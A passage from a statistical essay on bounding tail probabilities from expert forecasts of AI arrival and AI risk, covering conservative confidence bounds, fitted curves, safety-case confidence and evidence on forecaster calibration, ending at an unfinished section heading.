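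For a single date, Bertsimas and Popescu show how to compute exact limits from any number of averages (of the date, its square, its cube and so on) without a grid. With many uncertain quantities, several versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of quantities grows. This affects risk models with many uncertain inputs, but not an office asking about one date.

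### When the uncertain quantity is itself a probability

Risk experts often give a level of confidence instead of a distribution, such as "I'm 95% sure that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000." The office needs the overall chance of the event, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. The remaining 5% can raise that average far above 1 in 1,000, so rounding that figure up a little for safety may not be enough.

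In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate how high the average risk can be when an expert is not certain of a claimed upper limit. Let *y* be that limit and *x* the expert's doubt, so that the expert's confidence is 1 − *x*. The average is highest when every possible risk is as large as the expert's statement allows.

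1. With probability 1 − *x*, the claim is true and the risk is at most *y*. Set it to *y*.
2. With probability *x*, the claim is false and the risk could be anything up to 1. Set it to 1.
3. The average is (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x*, which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If an expert is 95% confident in a claimed probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from the expert's 5% doubt. Lowering the claim to 1 in a million at the same confidence would reduce the limit only to 5.0%, while keeping the claim at 1 in 1,000 and raising the confidence to 99% would reduce it to 1.1%.

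The formula grew out of a licensing problem. In the early 1990s, the designers of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor wanted its protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and the regulators eventually accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues describe an informal argument from the time, that reasonable confidence in the stronger claim made it safe to treat the weaker one as certain. By their formula, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

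They call the limit too conservative to be useful on its own, and show how much it improves once the system has a record of successful use. Take an expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000. Before any use, the limit on the chance of failure is about 1.05%. One successful demand lowers it to 0.30%, because the success rules out software that always fails. After 50 successes it is 0.057%, close to the 0.05% that the expert originally claimed. It can't fall below 0.05% without further beliefs from the expert.

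This helps with AI only when the same system faces many similar, representative demands and someone would notice every failure. A record of harmless customer conversations is weak evidence of how the system would handle an attacker looking for a weakness, or of how a newer model would behave. There are no repeated trials for a single catastrophe.

#### Lowering the limit on a risk

An expert can also lower the limit by saying how high the risk could be if the claim is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces the 1 in step 2 with a worst plausible risk. If the expert who is 95% sure of 1 in 1,000 is also certain that the risk is no more than 10%, the limit drops from 5.1% to 0.6%. The expert needs good grounds for that certainty, since the whole reduction depends on it.

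Their example has 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in a billion and a worst plausible rate of 1 in 1,000. This gives a limit of about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where a careful assessment was badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses of this kind are wrong quite often, which is a reason not to assume the doubt is tiny.

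Fallback claims can tighten the bound while requiring less certainty. Suppose the expert gives 95% to a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, 4% to a risk between that and 1 in 100, and 1% to anything higher. Placing each share at the top of its range limits the overall risk to about 1.1%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general problem with any number of ranges and a record of past successes and failures. As the ranges become narrower, the worst case approaches the answer from the expert's full distribution.

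A set of beliefs can be the worst case for one question but not for another, so an office can't freely reuse a limit from one question to answer another. Suppose the expert is 95% sure that the risk of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000 in each year. The limit for a single year is then 5.1%. Treating that limit as the risk in ten separate years gives a total of about 41%, but the correct ten-year limit is 5.9%. The first total is too high because it counts the 5% doubt about the claim in every year. That doubt should count only once, even if the catastrophe would happen in the first year if the claim were false.

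#### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in one part of a safety case, the argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The argument had seven components, all of which had to hold.

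They combined the components in two ways, by adding up the doubts and by multiplying the confidence levels. Either way, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be only 65% by adding the doubts or 70% by multiplying. Multiplying assumes that the components are independent, while adding the doubts gives a lower limit that holds however the errors are related, much like a distribution-free bound.

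Barrett and colleagues expect confidence levels as high as 99.3% to be very hard to justify, especially for judgments about future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. They suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help.

Even 95% confidence in the conclusion would leave a large possible risk. If "safe enough" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, the formula from software safety again gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the risk. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can choose between a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. The weaker claim often gives a lower limit. For example, 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 100 gives a limit of 2.0%.

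## Fitting a curve and reading the tail from it

For arrival within 5 years, the limits from a mean and a standard deviation are 36% for the pooled forecast and 20% when the office bounds A and B separately. If those limits are too wide to use, the office can fit a curve and read a single figure off it.

### The steps

1. Choose a family of curves. The members share a formula and differ only in a few adjustable numbers, the parameters. For an arrival time, the usual candidates are the gamma, lognormal and Weibull families, which start at zero and have a long late tail. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, the usual choice is the beta family.
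2. Choose what to match, such as the mean and standard deviation, or the expert's quantiles.
3. Choose a measure of error, also called a *loss function*. The analyst needs one whenever the expert has given more numbers than the curve has parameters, because the curve will then usually miss some of them.
4. Solve for the parameters, with a formula if one exists and otherwise by computer.
5. Inspect the misses. Compare the curve with everything the expert said, including numbers left out of the fit, and look for probability on impossible dates.

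### Matching a mean and a standard deviation

For three families, simple formulas convert a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* into the parameters. In the table, ln is the natural logarithm.

| Family | Possible values | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Above zero | shape = *m*²/*s*², scale = *s*²/*m* |
| Lognormal | Above zero | variance of the logarithm: *v* = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²); mean of the logarithm: ln *m* − *v*/2 |
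| Beta | 0 to 1 | *c* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1, then α = *mc* and β = (1 − *m*)*c* |

For the pooled forecast, with a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 15, the gamma curve has a shape of 625/225, or 2.78, and a scale of 9 years. The lognormal curve has a log-mean of 3.07 and a log-variance of 0.307, or a log standard deviation of 0.555. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61, which is 2.63 standard deviations below the log-mean, so the lognormal curve puts only 0.4% of its probability below 5 years.

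Under a Weibull curve, the chance that AI hasn't arrived *t* years from now is exp(−(*t*/scale)^shape). A normal curve uses the mean and standard deviation directly, but the Weibull curve's shape has to be found numerically. Here the shape is 1.72 and the scale is 28 years.

The last column of the table comes from fitting a curve to A's forecast and another to B's, then averaging their probabilities.

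| Curve | Within 5 years | Within 25 years | 75 years or more | Within 5 years, A and B fitted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 61% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Gamma | 2.9% | 58% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Weibull | 5.0% | 56% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Normal | 9.1% | 50% | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| Cantelli's bound | 36% | 100% | 8.3% | 20% |

The four curves give similar probabilities of arrival within the next 25 years, with the highest about 1.2 times the lowest. For the next 5 years, the highest is 21 times the lowest. The order also reverses between the two tails. The lognormal gives the lowest chance of very early arrival and the highest chance of very late arrival, so an office worried about both can't pick one family as the cautious choice.

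The early figures differ because the curves approach zero at different speeds, so the estimate depends more on the choice of curve family when the deadline is nearer. If the deadline were two and a half years away, the Weibull would give 1.6%, the gamma 0.5% and the lognormal 0.005%.

The normal curve's 9.1% includes 4.8 percentage points for arrival before today. Removing that part and rescaling the rest leaves a 4.6% chance of arrival in the next five years, but it also changes the curve's mean to 26.6 years and its standard deviation to 13.5 years, so the curve no longer matches the pool.

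All these probabilities are far below Cantelli's 36%. Assuming a single peak and ruling out past dates had already lowered that limit to 14.7%, and the rest of the drop, to 5.0% or 0.4%, comes from the formula for the chosen family. A forecaster's distribution could have a single peak and the same mean and standard deviation, yet give a 10% chance of arrival within 5 years.

#### Fitting A and B separately

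A gamma distribution fitted to A's forecast gives a 0.38% probability of arrival within 5 years, and one fitted to B's gives 0.05%. Their average is 0.2%, less than a tenth of the 2.9% from a gamma fitted to the pooled summaries. Much of the pooled standard deviation of 15 years comes from the distance between A and B, but the pooled fit represents it as one broad hump around year 25, which puts some probability before year 5.

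An office that has both experts' summaries should therefore fit them separately, just as it should bound them separately. But the tail estimates still depend on the distribution family. The figures in the last column range from 0.03% to 2.3%, a factor of about 70.

### Matching quantiles

Most AI surveys publish quantiles, so an analyst usually has to fit a curve to those. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that their panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Counting from the end of 2026, these dates are 13, 24 and 39 years away.

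A two-parameter curve can pass through two of these points. The first two are closest to the office's 2031 deadline, so it makes sense to fit those and use the 2065 point to check the curve.

| Curve through the 2039 and 2050 points | Year it reaches 75% | Chance by the end of 2031 | Chance after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 2070 | 4% | 11% |
| Gamma | 2066 | 6% | 5% |
| Weibull | 2065 | 7% | 3% |

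The lognormal reaches 75% five years too late, while the Weibull reaches it in the right year. All three curves put some probability after 2100, which the survey's condition rules out, and the lognormal puts the most there. These checks give some reason to prefer the Weibull among the three, but a good match in 2065 is only weak evidence about 2031.

The three families now give 4% to 7% for early arrival, a much narrower range than the 0.4% to 5.0% they gave for the two-expert pool. Most of the narrowing comes from the 25% point. Any curve through it must put a quarter of the probability in the first 13 years, so the families can differ only in how much of that quarter falls in the first five.

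### When a curve can't match three points

Fitting becomes harder when an expert's quantiles are very unevenly spaced. Lifland's forecast for automated coding gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% in late 2043, more than forty years too early, and gives a chance of over 99.9% by 2085.

Adamczewski found many responses like this in the AI Impacts data. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't match every set of three points. A third parameter may not be enough, since he couldn't get the generalised gamma, which has three, to fit every set either, though he has no proof that it can't.

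Earlier analyses of the survey minimised the squared error, which made the worst fits worse. If an expert states a probability *p* for some date and the curve gives *q*, the squared error is (*p* − *q*)², and the analyst chooses the curve with the lowest total over the three points. When a gamma couldn't match all three, this method often fitted two almost exactly and left a large error at the third, instead of spreading the error across them. The badly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the median.

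One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gave 99.98%. The fit therefore cut the chance of the milestone taking longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Under squared error, this miss of about ten percentage points counts about the same as turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski judges that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

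He recommends the *log loss* instead, which for each point is

−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)]

The log loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and it rises steeply as *q* approaches 0% or 100%. Turning 90% into 99.98% adds about 26 times as much to the loss as turning 50% into 59.98%. Turning a stated 10% into 0.02% at the early end would add the same amount as turning 90% into 99.98%. With log loss, neither the 10% nor the 90% point was effectively ignored any longer, though the fits still couldn't match all three points exactly.

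### Curves that pass through every point

An analyst can match the expert's quantiles exactly by using a family of distributions built to pass through them. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews several such families. One of the best known is the *metalog*, which Keelin introduced in 2016.

Most curves are defined by a formula that takes a date and gives a probability. A metalog works the other way round, taking a cumulative probability *p* and giving the corresponding value. With three terms, the formula is

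value = *a* + *bL* + *c*(*p* − 0.5)*L*, where *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The first two terms alone give a symmetrical hump centred at *a*, with a width set by *b*. The third term adds skew by stretching one side and squeezing the other. Three quantiles give three equations, which are easy to solve because *a*, *b* and *c* only multiply known numbers. An analyst with five quantiles can add two more terms. Some sets of quantiles produce an impossible curve, on which the date gets earlier as the cumulative probability rises, so the analyst has to check for this.

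For an arrival time, the formula should use the logarithm of the number of years until arrival, which keeps every date in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's three points, 2039, 2050 and 2065, give *a* = ln 24, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.23. The curve passes exactly through all three and gives a 6.8% chance of arrival by the end of 2031.

Using the years themselves instead of their logarithms would give 10.7%, but more than half of that probability would be for arrival before the end of 2026. A curve that matches every stated quantile can still give unreasonable probabilities outside their range.

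Adamczewski used a similar approach in his reanalysis. His "flexible distributions" match any number of points exactly, and the analyst can set a lower limit, an upper limit or both. The mathematical details are proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can reproduce his results.

### Does the family matter beyond the points?

Adamczewski tried gamma, Weibull, generalised gamma and flexible curves, with both loss functions for the standard families, and found that these choices hardly affected the survey's combined forecast. He tentatively suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small.

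This is more reassuring for the survey's headline years, such as the year with a 50% chance, than for the next five years, because many respondents gave no number for a date that early. Among those asked when there would be a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks, the median answer was five years. For roughly half of this group, the chance within five years is therefore below 10%, and its exact value has to be read from the fitted curve. Each of these people contributes between 0% and 10%, so changing the curve family can move the group's average by at most about five percentage points.

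Five points is a small shift on a 0% to 100% chart, but it could easily change a decision about a rare event. The problem is greater for the automation of all occupations. About 85% of the answers put the 10% year more than ten years away, so the five-year forecast comes almost entirely from the curves. Almost any average between 0% and 10% would be consistent with those people's answers. Averaging might offset one person's errors with another's, but that can't happen with a single expert.

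Exact fits have the same weakness. Perepolkin and colleagues describe families of distributions in which an analyst can replace the bell curve at the core of the formula with a heavier-tailed one and still match the same quantiles. For example, the Myerson distribution stretches a normal curve to fit three quantiles. Applied to the logarithm of the years, it matches the Forecasting Research Institute's three points and gives 6.9% for arrival by the end of 2031. With a Cauchy curve at its core, which has much heavier tails, it matches the same three points but gives 13.6%, and the office can't tell from those points which figure is right.

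Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, tested whether a curve could recover a quantile it hadn't been given. They used data from 49 studies with 530 experts. In the studies where experts had given five percentiles, the researchers removed two and tried to recover them from the other three, using metalogs and *piecewise uniform* curves, which spread the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. They conclude that neither kind of curve can effectively predict a removed quantile.

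An office that fits a curve to quartiles and reads a 2% quantile from it is attempting much the same thing, but has no expert answer to check the result against.

#### The expert panel's fits

To separate individual uncertainty from disagreement, Murphy and colleagues had to fit a curve to each expert's 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile. They used a beta curve for quantities with limits on both sides, such as a share of work hours, and a gamma curve for those with a limit on only one side. They then pooled the fitted curves.

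They chose the parameters by *least squares on the quantile function*. For a work-hours question, they minimised the squared differences between the percentages of hours the expert stated and the percentages at which the fitted curve reaches cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. Errors are therefore measured in the units of the quantity itself, rather than in probability as in AI Impacts' earlier fits.

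Half of each expert's probability lies outside the two quartiles, and the fitted curve determines how far out it extends. Murphy and colleagues warn that their procedure has to extrapolate there and may be less reliable in the tails, so they publish the raw quartiles beside the fitted results. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the pooled curve runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. In the raw data, the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's own quartiles are 9% and 28%.

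These quartiles give a good idea of what most experts expect. But estimating the chance that the share stays below 2% means relying on the beta curve, and even the split between uncertainty (49%) and disagreement (51%) depends partly on the tails.

### Curves for risk estimates

A beta curve can describe how experts' probabilities of catastrophe vary. Suppose their answers have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 15%. The formula gives *c* = 0.09/0.0225 − 1 = 3, so α is 0.3 and β is 2.7. Under this curve, 3.4% of the experts give a probability above 50%. Cantelli's bound allows up to 12.3% of them to give 50% or more. Both figures are shares of experts, not probabilities of catastrophe.

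To reach the bound, 12.3% of the experts would have to answer exactly 50% and everyone else about 4.4%. The second group is unlikely to agree so closely, but a cluster at 50% is quite plausible because people like round numbers. A smooth curve puts nobody at exactly 50%, so it can understate the share who answer "50% or more".

The fitted beta also implies that 36% of the experts answered below 1% and that the median answer was about 3%. Anyone with the individual answers can check these figures and count how many answers are above 50% without fitting a curve. The fit is useful mainly when a report gives only the mean and standard deviation.

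#### Beta and PERT curves in AI risk models

In their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues fit beta curves to probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. A beta curve can be strongly skewed in either direction and always stays between 0% and 100%. To update it with yes-or-no evidence, the analyst only has to add the number of successes to α and failures to β.

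For quantities, such as the damage from an attack, they use a *PERT* curve, which is a beta curve stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with its peak at *m*. Its mean is fixed at

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of attack. They treat each expert's best guess as the peak of the curve, because research on elicitation suggests that people tend to report the value they find most likely, even when asked for another kind of average. A computer then adjusts *a* and *b* until the curve's quantiles match the expert's stated range and level of confidence.

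The best guess shouldn't go directly into a calculation of average harm. If the most likely damage from an attack is $2 million, and the fitted minimum and maximum are $1 million and $12 million, the mean is $3.5 million, 75% more than the best guess.

The same curve gives no chance of damage above $12 million. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 0.2%, and Cantelli's bound allows up to 4.0%. A hard maximum is sensible for a probability, but the maximum for damage depends on how the computer happened to fit the expert's range. This is another reason to follow the researchers' advice and model tail risks separately.

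Murray and colleagues acknowledge that gamma and lognormal curves could also be used for costs. They kept to the beta family so that the first version of their method would be simple and easy to reproduce.

### Convenience and causal reasons

Perepolkin and colleagues observe that analysts often choose a distribution family because it fits easily with the rest of their statistical model or because their software supports it. Adamczewski notes that the earlier AI Impacts analyses gave no justification for using the gamma distribution, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family in this case.

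Choosing a distribution family for convenience does little harm near the middle of a forecast, where the expert's numbers constrain the curve. A simple, well-known curve is also easy for others to check. But in the tails, an analyst needs some reason to think that the quantity behaves as the formula implies.

Software security offers an example of such a reason. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) examines how the daily risk that attackers exploit a software flaw changes after the flaw becomes public. This daily risk, given that no exploit has happened yet, is called a *hazard*. Attackers move on to newer flaws, so the hazard should fall over time rather than stay constant, and a Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 describes a falling hazard.

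They estimated the shape from 1,362 flaws in a US government catalogue of known attacks and got 0.605. With a shape of 0.5, the low end of the range they recommend, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of what it was on day 1. The data are imperfect, because a flaw may enter the catalogue long after the first attack and the catalogue reflects the government's priorities. But they had a mechanism that suggested the family and many past cases from which to estimate the shape.

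The arrival of advanced AI has no such record, though an expert may still have a view about the hazard. In the fits to the pooled forecast, the three families that exclude past dates imply different things about a world in which AI keeps failing to arrive:

- The Weibull's hazard keeps rising, so each further year of waiting makes arrival in the next year more likely.
- The gamma's hazard rises but levels off at about 11% a year.
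- The lognormal's hazard rises at first and eventually falls towards zero, as it might if a long delay showed that the problem was much harder than it had seemed.

The office can describe these three patterns to an expert and ask which is closest. However, the patterns differ most in later decades, so the answer may not be very informative about the next five years.

A gamma curve whose shape is a whole number also has a causal interpretation: it describes the wait for that many breakthroughs in a row, each with the same constant hazard. A's forecast fits a gamma with a shape of 9 and a scale of 1.67 years, which is what A would forecast if A believed that AI needed nine more breakthroughs averaging 20 months each. AI would then arrive within 5 years only if the nine breakthroughs came unusually fast, which has a 0.38% chance. If A believes this, the low figure follows from that belief and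 not just from the analyst's choice of curve.

The tail estimate still depends on how sure A is about the nine breakthroughs. Suppose A gives a 5% chance that a single breakthrough would be enough, with a constant hazard and an average wait of 15 years. If a single breakthrough is enough, the chance of arrival within 5 years is 28%. The overall chance rises from 0.4% to 1.8%, and most of it now comes from the 5% doubt about the model. The mean is still 15 years and the standard deviation rises only from 5 years to 5.9, so an office looking at just the mean and standard deviation would see little sign of the change.

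## Checking expert tails against what happened

The limits and fitted curves for A and B all depend on means and standard deviations that could be wrong. Nobody can check a forecast of AI's arrival until AI arrives, but the office can check how well experts' probabilities have matched outcomes on other questions.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. It should rain on one in ten of the days that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, and nine in ten of their 90% intervals should contain the true value.

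### Why few outcomes can test a 1% forecast

Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If the expert is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If the true chance is 2%, there is still a 13% chance that none happens, so seeing none happen can't tell us which of the two is correct. To show at the usual 5% significance level that the true chance is below 1%, the office would need about 300 independent events with no occurrences, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

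Questions about AI are rarely independent. If 100 of them depend on whether language models keep improving, the expert could be wrong about most of them at once, so the record contains much less evidence than 100 independent questions would.

A good accuracy score doesn't prove calibration either. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compare two imaginary weather forecasters over 1,000 days. Both give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1 day in 100 in every group below 50%, and on 99 days in 100 in every group above. When the second forecaster says 45%, it rains only 1% of the time, yet this forecaster gets the better Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors (0.18 against 0.34, where lower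 is better). The second forecaster scores better because their forecasts separate wet days from dry ones more reliably, which is useful but doesn't make the stated probabilities right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was one of the few tests that included AI. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts in particular fields. During the tournament, superforecasters' dates for advanced AI moved closer together. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the results.

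Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

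| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the results depended largely on the same progress in language models, so the joint probability could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four individual probabilities. The four results in the table are therefore better read as a single large surprise.

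One surprise can still matter a lot. Suppose that before the olympiad the office was 90% sure that the superforecasters' 2.3% was about right, and gave a 10% chance that the true probability was 30%. The gold medal should raise that 10% to 59%.

The forecasters overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Moving every forecast towards faster progress would have made these errors worse.

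Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change works well on such questions until one of the events occurs, so a good score on them is weak evidence about how unlikely the events were.

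The institute also looked for a link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so these results are little help to an office deciding how much weight to give concerned and sceptical forecasters.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%. Starting from equal trust in the two numbers, the office should become 90% confident in the experts' number if Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. If he doesn't, its confidence in the superforecasters' number should rise only from 50% to 52%, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

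### The later panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel may be underestimating AI progress too. In the survey of April and May 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The forecasts used a measure from METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

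On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median for the end of the year. The experts' median will be too low if the record rises by more than another 18 minutes before then. A median should be too low half the time, so one miss would be only mild evidence of bias, though it would be in the same direction as the misses from 2022.

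The panel's longer forecast looks more doubtful. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach 8 hours around September 2027, but the median expert gives only a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030. The superforecasters' median year is 2028. An expert might have good reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians from different questions don't have to be consistent in the way one person's forecasts do. Still, the office could show an expert both answers and ask what would cause the slowdown.

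Panelists have also revised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among those who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are changes of opinion rather than outcomes, but the superforecasters, who had given less probability to the AI results of 2022–2025, made the larger change.

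### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

Overconfidence is common among people who assess uncertainty for a living. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident.

In Cooke's collection of expert-judgment studies, experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for quantities whose true values are known. In the 6,761 forecasts that Nane and Cooke use from 49 of these studies, the true values are concentrated at the very low and very high ends of the experts' distributions, as happens when intervals are too narrow.

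In a 2018 study of ice sheets and sea-level rise, 20 experts answered 16 questions with known answers. Of their 320 stated 90% intervals, between 54% and 60% contained the true value. The share is given as a range because in 19 cases the true value lies exactly on the edge of the interval after rounding. The best expert's intervals contained the true value on at least 14 of the 16 questions, and the worst expert's on at most 4.

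The low end of the experts' intervals is the closest match to an early-arrival forecast. The true value should fall below an expert's 5% quantile one time in twenty, but in this study it did so about one time in five. The experts also tended to miss on the same questions. On one question, 15 of the 20 set their 5% quantile above the true value. Averaging their forecasts could do little to correct an error that most of them made.

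This is one study with 16 questions, in a field far from AI, so the office shouldn't treat one in five as the failure rate of every 5% forecast. It does show that a panel of specialists can underestimate tail probabilities by a factor of four.

#### Scoring an expert on ten questions

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains how the collection's "statistical accuracy" score works. With three quantiles, an expert divides the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often it actually fell in each and computes

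2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges

where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the observed share in a range and *p* is the expected share. A chi-square table then gives the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the score.

Most studies have about ten such questions, which Cooke says is enough to reveal only gross differences. Suppose four of an expert's ten intervals miss the truth, two on each side, and the other six true values split evenly around the expert's medians. The sum is 6.2 and the score is about 0.10, so a test at the 5% level would not reject the expert, even though 40% of the intervals missed. Ten questions are too few to distinguish a 5% tail from a 10% tail, let alone to test a claimed 1% tail.

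#### What performance weighting changed

The scores can also be used to weight experts in a linear pool. Each expert's weight is their statistical accuracy score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their distributions are, or zero if their accuracy falls below a chosen cut-off. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this by setting the weights on 80% of the questions in each study and scoring the pool on the rest. Performance weighting got a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies.

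The gain from performance weights came from narrower forecasts. The average statistical accuracy score fell from 0.54 with equal weights to 0.43 with performance weights. A calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad, but an office worried about tails gains little by switching to performance weights.

Central estimates improved more clearly. Averaging the experts' medians produced an error 1.65 times as large as that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times as large as that of the equal-weight pool's median. In one study, experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

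The weights can be unstable. For the ice-sheet study, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tried 560 ways of choosing the questions that set the weights (*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, 2019). Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one of them, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, tested whether agreement among experts is a sign of accuracy. Across 40 panels with at least ten experts each, agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. If A and B come to agree on a date, they may have come to share the same mistake.

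### What wrong summaries do to a bound

The ice-sheet results give some idea of how wrong a stated standard deviation could be. On a normal curve, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the mean, and a 60% interval extends 0.84. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, the standard deviation should be about twice what the expert stated.

The table shows how such errors change the chance of arrival within 5 years. The first row uses the pooled summaries for A and B. The other rows show the chance if the correct mean or standard deviation differs from the pooled value.

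| Mean | Standard deviation | Cantelli's bound | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 15 years | 36% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 25 years | 30 years | 69% | 26% | 11% |
| 15 years | 15 years | 69% | 28% | 18% |

Doubling the standard deviation raises the cap from 36% to 69%. Moving the mean ten years earlier has the same effect, because the cap depends only on how many standard deviations lie between the mean and the deadline.

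An office that reports "at most 36%" should add that the bound assumes the mean and standard deviation are correct, the assumption most likely to fail. Fitted curves depend on the same two numbers and are more sensitive to them. When the standard deviation doubles, the gamma estimate rises ninefold, while the bound less than doubles.

Bounding A and B separately doesn't remove the problem. If both experts understate their standard deviations by half, the correct figures are 10 years for A and 30 for B. The deadline is then one standard deviation before each mean instead of two, so the limit for each expert rises from 20% to 50%. The pooled standard deviation rises to only 24.5 years because the distance between the two means hasn't changed, and the pooled limit becomes 60%. The separate bounds are still tighter, but the office would have been wrong to call 20% the highest possible chance.

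A limit from an early quantile depends on the experts' calibration. If events that an expert calls 10% likely happen 25% of the time, the expert's 10% year gives a limit of 25%, not 10%.

### Whether tournaments can measure tail risk

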